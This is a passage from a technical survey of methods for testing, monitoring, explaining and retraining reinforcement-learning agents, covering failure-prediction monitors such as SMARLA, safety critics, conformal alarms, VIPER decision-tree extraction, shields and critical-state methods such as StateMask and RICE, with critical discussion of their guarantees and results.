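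Stale labels also make the surrogates look better than they are. Judged by the recorded outcomes, DreamTest's advantage in prediction would have been 111% on parking, 18% on Humanoid and 49% on DonkeyCar, larger in each case than with the correct outcomes. Counts of failures found can also be inflated, because a search that starts from recorded failures can find them again. In one DonkeyCar experiment, a genetic search guided by DreamTest produced an average of 36.8 failures per run, of which 33 were exact copies of failures in the log. Earlier studies counted such copies, so they may account for part of INDAGO's 50% advantage.

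The log is still useful. DreamTest learns from stale labels, yet it ranks the finished agent's failures better than competing methods do. But a recorded failure only suggests where to look, so a developer should rerun it before retraining on it.

### Watching an episode as it unfolds

A run-time monitor estimates, during an episode, the chance that the episode will end in failure. The monitor in *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) groups states by Q-value, as STARLA does, and uses a random forest to update the estimate after every step from the groups visited so far. SMARLA is trained on random runs of the finished agent, which avoids stale labels but requires many runs. For Cart-Pole, it used 2,200 episodes, of which 215 were unsafe.

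Each tree in the forest gives its own probability of failure. SMARLA averages them and calculates a 95% confidence interval from how much they disagree:

average ± 1.96 × σ / √m

Here σ is the standard deviation of the trees' estimates and m is the number of trees. The monitor can then use any of three rules to raise an alarm:

- The upper end of the interval reaches 50%. This gives the earliest alarms and the most false ones.
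- The average itself reaches 50%.
- The lower end of the interval reaches 50%. This gives the fewest false alarms but the latest warning.

Suppose 100 trees average 45% with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The interval runs from about 39% to 51%, so only the upper-end rule raises an alarm. With 400 trees and the same standard deviation, the interval would narrow to about 42% to 48%, and none of the rules would raise an alarm. The interval measures how precisely the trees' average is estimated, not how likely the episode is to fail. Zolfagharian and colleagues overstate what it shows when they say the actual probability has a 97.5% chance of being below the upper end. The rules are better understood as three settings of the monitor's sensitivity.

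They tested SMARLA on 1,000 new episodes for each of three tasks. In Highway Driving, a car on a three-lane road has to drive fast for 30 steps without hitting anyone. The violations predicted and the steps remaining in the table are for the upper-end rule:

| Task | Violations predicted | Average steps left at alarm | False alarms, upper end | False alarms, average | False alarms, lower end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
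| Cart-Pole | 99 of 99 | 104 | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| Mountain Car | 132 of 132 | 74 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Highway Driving | 40 of 59 | 3 | 46 | 40 | 38 |

In Cart-Pole and Mountain Car, SMARLA predicted every violation with most of the episode still to run. It raised false alarms in about 1% of safe Cart-Pole episodes and 0.2% of safe Mountain Car episodes.

Highway Driving is closer to a task where an alarm would matter, but the monitor is much weaker there, missing 19 of 59 collisions. Zolfagharian and colleagues report that 44.6% of the episode remained on average when the alarm came, but the episodes were short. The alarm came at about step 4, about three steps before the collision, and in the worst case only one step was left.

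The false-alarm rate on Highway Driving was also low, at 4.8%, but the monitor raised more false alarms (46) than correct ones (40) because few episodes end in a collision. The reported weighted precision of 97% does not reflect this, because it averages over all episodes and most of them are safe. If crashes were rarer, an even smaller share of alarms would be correct, as happens with STARLA's rules.

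### What an earlier alarm costs

An operator can reduce false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence. On Cart-Pole, switching from the upper-end rule to the lower-end rule removes all 11 false alarms, but it delays the average alarm from step 41 to step 57 and cuts the shortest warning from 67 steps to 8. On Mountain Car, the same switch delays the alarm from step 21 to step 44 and avoids only one false alarm, so the upper-end rule is clearly better there.

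On Highway Driving, the choice of rule hardly matters. All three leave about three steps on average and raise around 40 false alarms, which suggests that the monitor lacks the information to distinguish safe from dangerous driving early on. Counting the car's visits to each abstract state, instead of only recording whether it visited, improved predictions later in the episode but raised false alarms under the upper-end rule from 46 to 67.

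Zolfagharian and colleagues also tried thresholds of 25% and 75%. The lower threshold gave earlier alarms and fewer misses, but more false alarms. They found 50% a reasonable balance but advise engineers to test thresholds on their own agent, because the right one depends on how much harm a miss or a false alarm would do. For example, a false alarm is a nuisance if it hands control to an attentive driver, but it could cause an accident if it triggers emergency braking in traffic.

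SMARLA must also handle abstract states missing from its training data. The monitor can either stop the run or ignore the unfamiliar state. The researchers chose to ignore such states because they were few and rarely affected the result. That choice is harder to justify in real-world use, where the agent may especially need monitoring in unfamiliar situations.

In all these tests the episode continued without intervention after the alarm, so the results show that time remained but not whether anyone could have used it to prevent the failure. *RESCUE* (2026) examines this question for robots by restoring the robot and its policy to a recorded state and measuring whether a given intervention would still rescue the task. It argues that a monitor should be judged together with the intervention it triggers, since an accurate alarm is of little use if it comes when nothing can be done.

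### Safety critics

A safety critic estimates the chance of future failure for each action in each state, so it can point to a safer action as well as warn of danger. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, define it by an equation much like the one for Q-values:

Q_safe(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[ Q_safe(s′, a′) ]

I(s) is 1 if state s is unsafe and 0 otherwise, so an unsafe state has a value of 1. In any other state, the value is γ times the average of Q_safe at the next step, where the policy takes action a′. During training, the value of an unsafe state spreads backwards to the actions that led to it, as reward does in ordinary Q-learning.

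If γ is 1, Q_safe is the probability that the agent will eventually fail. A smaller γ makes distant failures count for less. With γ = 0.9, a failure certain to happen in ten steps has a value of only 0.35, so the critic's output mainly reflects the risk of failure in the near future rather than over the whole episode.

Srinivasan and colleagues use the critic to block actions whose estimated risk exceeds a set limit. If every candidate action exceeds the limit, the agent takes the least risky one. They train the critic in a setting where failures do little harm, then use it to restrict the agent's actions while the agent learns a harder task.

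In simulation, a four-legged robot learning to run faster fell around 5% of the time with the critic and about three times as often without it. A robot hand learning to turn a cube dropped it less often with the critic than with any other method tested, but performed the task worse than an agent without a critic. The limit on risk controls how cautious the agent is. In a task where an agent could reach its goal by crossing a narrow bridge between two lava pits, a limit of 5% made it go the long way round, while a limit of 20% let it cross.

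Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the risk stays below the limit if four assumptions hold. The critic's estimates must be exact, its training data must cover everything the agent meets later, every safe state must offer a safe action, and any step that can lead to an unsafe state must do so with a probability above the limit. They do not claim that their experiments satisfy these assumptions. The first assumption is the hardest to satisfy, especially for failures that the critic has rarely seen. Developers can also use a critic's estimates to retrain the policy.

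### Alarms with statistical guarantees

Recent work on robots tries to limit false alarms without assuming the predictor is accurate. Much of it concerns vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These models learn largely from human demonstrations rather than reward. The same approach should still work for agents trained by reinforcement learning, because a monitor needs only recorded runs and their outcomes.

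Several of these methods build on an earlier monitor called SAFE, described in *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026). At each step, a small network takes the policy's internal activations and outputs a failure score. Engineers set the alarm threshold using conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a limit from past examples. They record the highest score in each of a set of successful runs and put the threshold just above most of these peaks. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) gives the resulting guarantee that the share of new successful runs that ever trigger an alarm is at most α, a level the engineer chooses. This holds if the new runs and the recorded runs are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same conditions.

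The guarantee requires enough successful runs. If five runs set the threshold, a sixth from the same conditions has a 1 in 6 chance of scoring higher than all of them, so no threshold based on those five can guarantee a false-alarm rate below about 17%. Guaranteeing a rate of at most 10% takes at least nine runs. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) had only five calibration runs on a real robot and therefore reported no false-alarm rate there.

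A limit on false alarms also doesn't limit missed failures, since a monitor that never raised an alarm would meet it. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), which presents a monitor called Sentinel, notes that guaranteeing detection would require calibrating on failed runs as well as successful ones. Failed runs are hard to collect for a good policy and can be expensive on a real robot.

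The assumption about conditions is the weakest point, because a robot often fails when something has changed. Rajaprakash and colleagues added runs with clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions to the data for training and calibrating the monitor. On a real robot arm running one policy, this raised the F1 score, averaged over a range of thresholds, from 0.41 to 0.54. Both scores were below the 0.73 obtained by simply calling every run a failure. About 58% of the runs must have failed for this baseline to score that high, and F1 does not count successful runs that are correctly left unflagged. With a second policy, the improved monitor beat the baseline, by 0.81 to 0.77.

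Another response is to keep updating the monitor after deployment. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* raised false alarms in 8% to 9% of successful runs across its test suites, while SAFE's fixed threshold raised them in up to 23%. Under compound drift, when failures were frequent, the updating monitor's false alarm rate rose to between 19% and 37%. On one suite, it raised an alarm in 48% of failing episodes before the time at which the fastest successful episode finished, compared with 39% for a monitor that had stopped updating. Even an alarm that early may come after the failure has become unavoidable.

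*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) monitors a learned barrier certificate rather than a failure score. A barrier certificate is a function meant to show that a system will stay out of its unsafe states. Because a learned certificate may be wrong, the monitor collects evidence against it as the episode runs. If the certificate is valid, suitable settings keep the chance of a false alarm at any point in the episode below a chosen level. An alarm is more specific than a high failure score because it indicates that the argument for safety may be invalid.

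### Choosing retraining situations without a reason

A developer can use predictions to find failures and retrain the agent without explaining why it fails. A surrogate can rank thousands of configurations, the simulator can confirm which of the top ones fail, and the agent can train on those. A monitor can also identify when the danger began to grow in each episode, which may be a better place to start training than the crash itself.

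A developer cannot tell from the scores whether 50 failures are 50 problems or one. In the DonkeyCar experiment where the genetic search mostly copied old failures, the few new ones fell into an average of 1.1 groups of similar behaviour per run. Training on that set would repeat almost the same crash. The developer also cannot tell from the scores whether the agent needs more practice, a different reward or a better view of its surroundings. INDAGO can show which setting raises its prediction most, but this explains only the surrogate's prediction, and the agent may fail for another reason.

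Zolfagharian and colleagues plotted SMARLA's estimated probability of failure alongside the cart's physical state for safe and unsafe episodes. In one unsafe episode, the probability climbed between steps 40 and 50, while the pole leaned right and the cart moved right to catch it. In a safe episode, the pole began to lean right at about step 60, but the agent reacted at once and caught it over a much shorter distance. The probability then fell again. The comparison suggests that the failure begins with a slow recovery, long before the cart reaches the edge. A developer could therefore start training episodes with the pole just beginning to lean.

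In a similar plot for Highway Driving, the probability of failure starts to rise at step 12, as the car closes in on a slower vehicle in the right-hand lane, and passes 50% at step 14. This suggests that retraining should include practice in approaching slower traffic at high speed.

In both cases a person inferred the reason from the plots, and the researchers hand-picked the episodes as representative. They did not check whether the pattern held across the other failures, or whether an earlier push would have kept the cart on the track. A developer could easily test the effect of an earlier push by restarting the unsafe episode at step 40 and pushing right sooner.

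## Turning the policy or its safety limits into readable rules

Testing an agent cannot establish what it would do in episodes nobody ran. A proof can cover every starting state in a stated range, but proofs about neural networks are slow and often fail, as König and colleagues found with their six Cart-Pole policies. Some researchers therefore first put the policy, or the limits on what it may do, into a form that a person can read and a program can check.

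With readable rules, an engineer may spot a dangerous action before it causes a failure, and can change the condition that leads to it without retraining the agent. Safety limits can also be much simpler than the policy. For example, "do not change lanes beside another car" is one short rule, while a policy for driving well must make many distinctions. Someone deciding whether to deploy the agent could then check whether the limits suit the intended use, instead of counting the failures that a search happened to find.

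### Copying a neural policy into a decision tree

Policy extraction trains a readable model to imitate a neural policy. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presents the best-known method, VIPER, which produces a decision tree whose paths end in actions rather than predictions of failure.

The obvious approach is to record the network's own runs and train a tree to predict its actions. The trouble is that the tree makes occasional mistakes, and each mistake can take it into states that the network never visited and the tree has no examples of. VIPER avoids this by collecting states from the tree's runs and asking the network what it would have done there:

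1. Run the current policy for a number of episodes and record the states. In the first round this is the network, and afterwards it is the latest tree.
2. Label each state with the action the network would take.
3. Add these examples to those from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a sample in which states where a mistake is costly appear more often.
5. Train a new tree on the sample and return to step 1.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the best of the trees. The weight of a state in step 4 is

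w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the future reward the network can expect from s by following its own policy, and the minimum is over all available actions. The weight is therefore the most that a single wrong action could cost. Suppose that near the centre of the Cart-Pole track the two actions are worth 150 and 148, and near the edge they are worth 120 and 10. The weights are 2 and 110, so VIPER is 55 times as likely to draw the state near the edge.

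Bastani and colleagues use a corridor example to show why each mistake should be weighted by the reward it loses. An agent has to walk left and then turn down to collect a reward, and a slightly smaller reward lies at the right-hand end. A policy that always goes left disagrees with the expert only at the turn, but earns nothing. A policy that always goes right disagrees with the expert almost everywhere but earns nearly the full reward, so simply counting mistakes would favour the worse policy.

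The weighting also makes the trees smaller, because they use fewer questions for states where the choice hardly matters. In the video game Pong, VIPER's tree needed 769 nodes (questions and final actions) to win every point, while a tree trained by the same kind of imitation without the weights needed 7,967. If a network gives action probabilities but no Q-values, VIPER uses the logarithms of the probabilities instead. These reflect how serious a mistake is only if the probabilities themselves do.

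### What the trees made provable

Each path through a tree is a short list of inequalities, such as "position below 1.8 and angle above 6 degrees". If linear equations also describe how the environment changes, a program called a solver can look for a starting state that satisfies the inequalities and ends in failure. The solver returns any such state it finds as a counterexample, and if none exists, the policy is safe within the stated range.

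Bastani and colleagues checked four properties:

| Task | Property | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | How far a state can shift before the action changes | 0.5 to 2.8 units for five states | Under 3 seconds per state |
| Toy Pong, with a wall as opponent | The paddle never misses the ball | Counterexample, then a proof after a repair | Under 5 seconds |
| Cart-Pole, moving right | The pole stays up | Proof | 1.5 seconds |
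| Cart-Pole, balancing | The cart and pole settle back to rest | Proof for a small region | 3.9 seconds |

For comparison, they ran a verification tool for neural networks on the same five Pong states. It took 12 to 649 seconds on four of them and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

The Cart-Pole proofs are more limited than they appear in the table. The proof that the pole stays up covers only the first ten steps of a 200-step episode and uses a linear approximation of the cart's motion. The balancing proof also uses an approximation, and it guarantees recovery only when all four state variables are within 0.03 of zero, while episodes start anywhere within 0.05. The guaranteed region is about 13% of the starting range by volume, though the true recovery region may be larger.

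The balancing tree did not come from a reinforcement learning agent either. The original network and its tree both earned perfect reward, but neither reliably brought the system to rest, because the reward only required that the pole not fall. The researchers discovered this gap between the reward and the property they wanted by attempting a proof; testing by reward could not have revealed it. They had to extract a tree from a conventional controller instead.

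### When the tree and the network differ

The toy Pong tree had 31 nodes and played perfectly in 50 test games, but the solver found that it can lose when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, because the paddle swings back and forth and can miss the ball. The neural network does not fail from that start, so the tree introduced this failure. A tree may also leave out a rare mistake that the network makes, and a proof about the tree would then mislead readers about the network's safety. Bastani and colleagues note that they had no way of knowing whether the network had other counterexamples.

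They address this by deploying the tree itself, so the proof applies to the policy that actually runs, and engineers can find and repair any failure the tree has introduced. In toy Pong, they located the region where the tree took a bad action and added one question at the top of the tree that selects a safer action there. Lengthening the paddle also worked. After either repair, the solver proved that the policy never loses from any start in the range. This uses the failure much more directly than retraining does.

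Deploying the tree is harder to recommend for larger tasks. For a simulated two-legged runner called half-cheetah, the tree earned 4,014 points against the network's 4,189, a small loss, but its 9,757 nodes are too many for a person to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a person cannot work through a deep tree to predict an action, even though a program can always list the questions that led to it. Some of the size may be avoidable, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees are not the smallest possible for their performance.

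If the network still chooses the actions, the readable version only describes it, and the accuracy of that description needs measuring. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) measures the accuracy of explanations written in ordinary language. It converts statements such as "the agent does this when speed is high and distance is low" into rules that select an action, then compares those actions with the ones the agent took and also runs the rules in the environment. An explanation that reads well but is wrong should score badly. However, high average agreement is weaker evidence about safety, because a description could match the agent in 99% of states and be wrong in the rare states where the agent fails.

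### Using rules to expose weaknesses

A description need not cover the whole policy. *Boolean Decision Rules for Reinforcement Learning Policy Summarisation* (2022) summarises the policy of an agent that moves around a grid containing lava, using rules made of conditions joined by "and" and "or". With hand-designed features, the rules were simple and general. The paper suggests using them to debug the agent or to forbid some of its actions.

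*Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* presents LEGIBLE, a tool that forces an agent to follow rules derived from its own behaviour and measures whether this improves its performance. The researchers tested it on six levels of Pac-Man and five driving tasks, with five trained policies for each.

LEGIBLE first runs the policy for 600 episodes and learns two kinds of rules. Positive rules describe when the agent takes an action. Negative rules describe when an action has the lowest Q-value, which LEGIBLE treats as a sign that the agent avoids it. One negative rule from Pac-Man is "do not go north if there is a wall to the north". The rule learner favours features that influence the agent's choices, and LEGIBLE keeps only rules that are at least 90% accurate and apply in at least 1% of cases.

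Next, LEGIBLE generalises each rule using relations a person has supplied. In Pac-Man, rotating the board by 90 degrees should rotate the correct action by the same amount, so the rule about north yields rules about east, south and west. In the driving tasks, a rule about changing to the left lane yields one about the right lane, and a rule about one nearby vehicle yields rules about the others.

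Finally, the agent plays under each set of generalised rules. If the positive rules that apply agree on one action, LEGIBLE makes the agent take it. Otherwise, it blocks the actions that the negative rules forbid and lets the agent take the remaining action with the highest Q-value. If the average return rises by a statistically significant amount, LEGIBLE reports a weakness, meaning that the agent learned the right behaviour in one situation but not in its mirror images. This also suggests to developers what the agent should practise.

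In the Pac-Man levels, 8% to 16% of LEGIBLE's rule sets revealed a weakness, against at most 4% of randomly generated ones. In the driving tasks, LEGIBLE's rate was 5% to 16%, but random rules did better in three of the five. The 5% rate on the basic highway task could be chance, because the test used a 5% significance threshold. The researchers suggest that their relations may fit some driving tasks poorly, or that the policies there may have faults unrelated to symmetry.

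They then combined the helpful rule sets and compared the result with training the agent for twice as long. Four of the eleven tasks show the range:

| Task | Original return | Twice the training | Guided by rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, full-size level | 1,590.5 | 1,552.4 | 2,013.6 |
| Highway, fast version | 48.1 | 74.3 | 193.8 |
| Roundabout | 361.0 | 499.0 | 777.2 |
| Intersection | 11.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 |

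The rules led to higher returns than extra training in all eleven tasks, which suggests that more of the same training would not have fixed these gaps. But returns don't measure how often the agent fails. An agent that stops walking into walls earns a higher return because it wastes fewer steps, and it may still run into ghosts as often as before. To find failures with this method, testers would have to compare how often the agent breaks a safety requirement with and without each rule. The rules also have to stay active at run time. The researchers are exploring ways to train the improvements into the policy but have not yet reported results.

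### Explaining why a shield blocks an action

A shield leaves the neural policy in place and blocks actions whose calculated risk is too high. The safety critic of Srinivasan and colleagues similarly blocks risky actions, but it learns the risks from experience. A shield in the stricter sense calculates risk from a world model that lists the states, the actions and the probability of each outcome. It also needs a safety specification, such as "never fall into a hole".

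Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of a state as the chance of breaking the specification within h steps even if the agent acts as safely as possible. The risk of an action a is then

risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · risk(s′, h − 1)

The sum weights the risk of each possible next state s′ by its probability. The shield allows the action if the result is at most ε, a limit the user sets. If every action exceeds the limit, the shield allows only the least risky one.

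In Frozen Lake, one of the test tasks, an agent crosses a grid of ice and has a 5% chance of slipping in the wrong direction at each move. In a hypothetical move where any slip ends in a hole and the intended square has a remaining risk of 2%, the total risk is 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 1, or 6.9%, which is below the researchers' limit of 7.5%. If the intended square had a remaining risk of 5%, the total would be about 9.8% and the shield would block the move.

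The finished shield is a table of allowed actions for every state, which is as hard to read as a neural network. Rieder and colleagues explain it with three small trees. The first sorts states into safe (all actions allowed), critical (some allowed), dangerous (every action above the risk limit) and unsafe (the specification already broken). The second covers the critical or dangerous states that reach the same end point in the first tree, and shows which actions the shield allows there. The third lists the most likely ways a blocked action would lead to harm, adding them until their combined probability exceeds the limit.

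Suppose a car is at position 3 with an obstacle at position 7. The first tree shows that the state is critical because the obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away. The second shows that only braking is safe when the obstacle is less than 5 metres away. The third shows that keeping the current speed would bring the car to position 5, after which it would collide within two steps even if it braked.

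Sizes for the driving tasks and for an aircraft taxiing along a centreline were as follows, with averages for the action trees:

| Task | Shield table | One tree for everything | State tree | Action tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
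| Taxiing, first version | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Taxiing, second version | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

Most of the reduction comes from using a tree at all. Splitting the tree into levels helps mainly when the single tree is large, as with three lanes and variable speed, where a user would read about 100 nodes instead of 555. Rieder and colleagues measure how understandable an explanation is by its number of nodes and leave a user study to future work.

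These trees avoid VIPER's problem of imperfect imitation, because the state tree classifies every state in the model exactly as the shield's risk calculation does. However, the tree explains only the safety limit. An operator can learn why the shield blocked a lane change, but not why the policy selected it. A developer could record the blocked actions and use those situations for retraining, since they show where the policy still selects unsafe actions.

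### Searching where the summary is thin

Rieder and colleagues assume that someone supplies the world model. If nobody does, engineers can estimate one from recorded runs, but it will be unreliable wherever the agent seldom went. In *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025) first check such a model and then search for failures in situations it covers poorly.

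Their method groups similar recorded states into the nodes of a graph and describes each node in words. Each arrow shows how often the agent moves from one node to another. A learned safety critic marks a node as unsafe if the node's estimated risk is high. A program called a model checker then tests whether the agent has at least a required probability of reaching its goal without entering an unsafe node. If not, the checker returns a path through the graph that shows what goes wrong.

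If the check finds nothing, the method starts new runs from the riskiest recorded states. Five models estimate how familiar each state is, and strong disagreement among them means that the recordings cover that state poorly. When a state is familiar, the search alters it in a direction where the agent's value estimates are inconsistent, then continues from the altered state.

The researchers tested two navigation tasks and one in which the agent uses insulin to control a simulated diabetes patient's blood sugar. The model checker found only 5 to 11 violations per task. The search found 94 and 86 in the navigation tasks, more than either rival method. In the insulin task, a rival fuzzer found the most, 100, but they were much closer to situations already in the recordings.

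A later experiment added a shield that hands control to a separate safety policy whenever the estimated risk is too high. The model checker then found no violations in either navigation task, but the search still found 63 and 57. Anyone relying on the model checker alone would have approved an agent that still had about two thirds of its known violations.

The violations this search reports need some caution, because it flags a state when the critic's risk estimate exceeds a threshold, whether or not a collision follows. It also alters states directly, so some may be ones the agent would never reach. The graph is imprecise too, giving the agent's actual action in 83% of groups in one navigation task, 51% in the other and 37% in the insulin task. With that much disagreement, the path to a violation found by the model checker should be rerun with the real agent before the violation is taken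 as proof that the policy is unsafe, although Le and colleagues write that it is proof.

They also prove that the method misses an existing violation with probability at most δ. The proof assumes that every unsafe path either appears in the graph or starts at a point the graph marks as risky, that the critic is accurate everywhere, and that the familiarity models nearly always detect gaps in the data. These assumptions are hardest to justify in the poorly recorded regions the search is meant to cover.

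### Patching a policy and showing the result to people

*xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for developers and users that uses the same kind of graph. Each node shows estimates of future reward and future risk. A developer can pick out the high-risk nodes and force the agent to take harmful actions there to see how badly it copes. In one navigation task, doing this half the time cut the agent's safety score by about 72%.

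The developer then patches the agent without retraining it. When the estimated risk of an action exceeds a threshold, a separate safety policy chooses a different action. A new graph shows the developer which decisions come from the original policy and which from the safety policy. Because the original policy doesn't change, the patch is quick to add and remove, but it doesn't prevent any failure that the risk estimate misses.

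Shefin and colleagues tested the explanations on 270 people, some students and some recruited online. One group saw only the reward and risk estimates for single states, another saw a graph without these estimates, and a third saw the xSRL graph, which includes both estimates. Participants had to predict the agent's action, give the reason for it, say whether the agent would reach its goal safely, and pick the safer of two agents.

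| Explanation | Correct, unpatched agents | Correct, safer agents | Picked the safer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates only | 48% | 69% | 70% |
| Graph only | 60% | 74% | 84% |
| xSRL | 60% | 77% | 81% |

The graph helped, but adding the estimates made little difference. The gain from 74% to 77% is ten more correct answers out of 270, which could easily be chance, and xSRL did slightly worse at helping people pick the safer agent. Every group received an explanation and also watched videos of the agents succeeding and failing, so the last column may partly reflect what participants saw in the videos. Few participants are likely to resemble the engineers who would have to approve or repair an agent.

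The graphs people saw were also rough approximations. They predicted the original agent's actions 63% of the time, but the three safer agents' actions only 32% to 34% of the time, so a person could understand a graph perfectly and still expect the wrong action.

### Models of the environment and readable features

A calculated guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model behind it. If the ice in the Frozen Lake example made the agent slip 10% of the time instead of 5%, the move that the shield allowed at a calculated risk of 6.9% would carry a risk of at least 11.8%, well above the limit. The explanation would not reveal the error, because the trees would accurately describe the wrong model.

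Defenders of these methods reply that a usable model is often available. Bastani and colleagues point out that engineers have equations of motion for most real robots, and that a proof can use upper and lower bounds to allow for approximation errors. A shield's model also only has to cover what matters for safety, such as distances and speeds. This works better for an aircraft on a taxiway than for a driver in city traffic, where the most important unknown is what other people will do.

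Readable rules also need inputs that people can interpret. The Pong tree used the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle rather than the screen image, and the graphs of Le and colleagues do not work with images. Bastani and colleagues consider this requirement reasonable for safety-critical systems, since most proofs need a model expressed in such quantities anyway. Someone still has to choose the right measurements. The Frozen Lake trees stayed small partly because the researchers supplied the distance to the nearest hole, a kind of feature they hope to generate automatically.

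For agents that work from cameras, a separate neural network can turn the image into a list of objects and their positions, as several of the methods cited in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* do. This makes the rules readable again, but the proof does not cover the network's errors. If the network reports that a car 5 metres away is 15 metres away, a tree that correctly brakes at 5 metres will not brake.

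## Finding the decisive moments of an episode and retraining from them

A failing episode may last hundreds of steps, but often only a few of them decide how it ends. Once developers know which steps those are, they can look at them directly, on video if necessary, so this kind of explanation works even for agents whose inputs are too complicated for readable rules. It is also easy to test, because developers can restore the simulator to one of those steps, try another action and see whether the failure still happens.

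The same moment is a good place to start retraining. Suppose a dangerous situation comes up in one of every 50 episodes, and each episode lasts 200 steps. In ordinary training, the agent practises handling it about once every 10,000 steps. If training episodes start in that situation, the agent practises handling it in every episode.

### Critical states and Q-values

A critical state is one in which the agent's choice of action strongly affects how the episode ends. Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, measure this by how much the Q-values of the available actions differ:

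importance(s) = Var[ Q(s, a) ], with every action a equally likely

The formula comes from uncertainty about the total reward, which can vary because of the agent's next action and because of everything that happens afterwards. Subtracting the average variance that remains once the action is known leaves the part due to the choice, which is the variance of the Q-values. If two Cart-Pole actions are worth 150 and 148, the importance is 1. If they are worth 120 and 10, it is 3,025. The top 10% of states by importance count as critical.

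They tested the measure on a maze of 121 squares with a column of cliffs down the middle and a single gap in it, and the gap scored highest. In the video game Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a moving plate, states were critical when the plate had to move to catch the ball, but not once it was sure to hit the ball whatever the agent did.

Karino and colleagues also used the scores to speed up learning. Their agent nearly always took the best action it knew in critical states and explored more elsewhere, which cut the median number of steps needed to learn the maze's shortest path from 22,815 to 6,450.

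The measure is less reliable for explaining failures, because Q-values are the agent's own estimates. A car that wrongly rates a blocked lane as highly as a free one would show little variance between their Q-values at the moment it chooses the blocked lane.

### EDGE and StateMask

*EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) avoids Q-values by learning from recorded episodes. Its model predicts an episode's final reward from the states and actions. The last stage of the model is a linear regression that gives each time step a weight, and the steps with the largest weights form the explanation. In the simplest version, these weights are the same for every episode, so to explain a particular episode, EDGE adds the steps that correlate strongly with the heavily weighted ones. Saulières shows the result for a lost game of Pong, with each frame coloured by its importance for the defeat. *Learning to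 Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) also predicts the total reward, but needs only video of the episodes.

*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that explanation methods that depend on recordings do not reliably estimate the importance of states missing from those recordings. A prediction can also be based on a step that accompanies failure without causing it.

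*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trains a second network, the mask, that either keeps the agent's action at each step (output 0) or replaces it with a random one (output 1). The mask is trained to replace many actions while keeping the average total reward close to the original agent's. The steps it leaves alone are therefore the important ones, and the probability of leaving a step alone is its importance score.

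In Pong, the paddle can move at random while the ball travels towards the opponent, because its moves don't affect the game during that time. When the ball is about to reach the paddle, a random move will probably lose the point.

A random action may cost reward only much later, so the mask itself learns by reinforcement learning, with the original agent frozen and treated as part of the environment. Training minimises

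| η(masked agent) − η(original agent) |

where η is the expected total reward. A further condition sets a minimum share of steps to mask, since a mask that never replaced an action would otherwise be a perfect solution. StateMask doesn't need the agent's Q-values or the inside of its network, only its observations and the actions it chooses.

### How RICE chooses where to restart

Much of the same team then built a retraining method on the mask, which Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, describe. They begin by simplifying how the mask learns. If random actions are never better on average than the agent's own, masking can only lower the total reward. The mask can then simply maximise reward, without the absolute difference. To keep it from never masking, RICE adds a bonus:

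mask's reward = r + α · m

Here r is the ordinary reward, m is 1 when the mask replaces the action and 0 when it doesn't, and α sets the size of the bonus. In effect, the mask replaces an action if doing so lowers the expected reward by less than α. Training this version took 16.8% less time on average than training StateMask, and its explanations were about as accurate.

RICE then retrains the agent from a mixture of starting states:

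μ(s) = β · d(s) + (1 − β) · ρ(s)

The distribution ρ gives the task's ordinary starts, d gives the critical states, and β is the share of training that begins from critical states. To obtain a critical state, RICE runs the original agent for an episode, finds the step with the highest mask score and restores the simulator to it. A made-up Cart-Pole episode might have these scores:

| Step | Situation | Mask score |
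|---|---|---|
| 10 | Cart near the centre, pole upright | 0.05 |
| 40 | Pole starting to lean right | 0.85 |
| 60 | Cart moving fast to the right under the pole | 0.55 |
| 88 | Cart about to cross the edge whatever the agent does | 0.10 |

Step 88 is closest to the failure but scores low because no action there can change the outcome. RICE would instead restart at step 40, with the cart and pole as they were at that step. With β = 0.25, about 250 of every 1,000 training episodes would start from critical states, each taken from a new run, and the rest would start near the centre as usual.

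A new start doesn't help if the agent repeats what it did before, so RICE also rewards it for reaching unfamiliar states. The bonus is

λ · | f(s′) − f̂(s′) |²

where f is a network with fixed random weights and f̂ is a second network that learns to reproduce its output. The error is large in states that f̂ has rarely seen and shrinks as the agent returns to them, so the bonus fades as exploration proceeds. The weight λ sets how much exploration counts against the task's own reward.

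### Results on eight tasks

Cheng and colleagues tested RICE on four simulated robots from the physics simulator MuJoCo and on four applications. In one application, selfish mining, an agent earns extra cryptocurrency by withholding newly mined blocks. In the other three, an agent defends a computer network, drives a car, or alters malware until a detector misses it. Researchers alter malware this way to find weaknesses in detectors.

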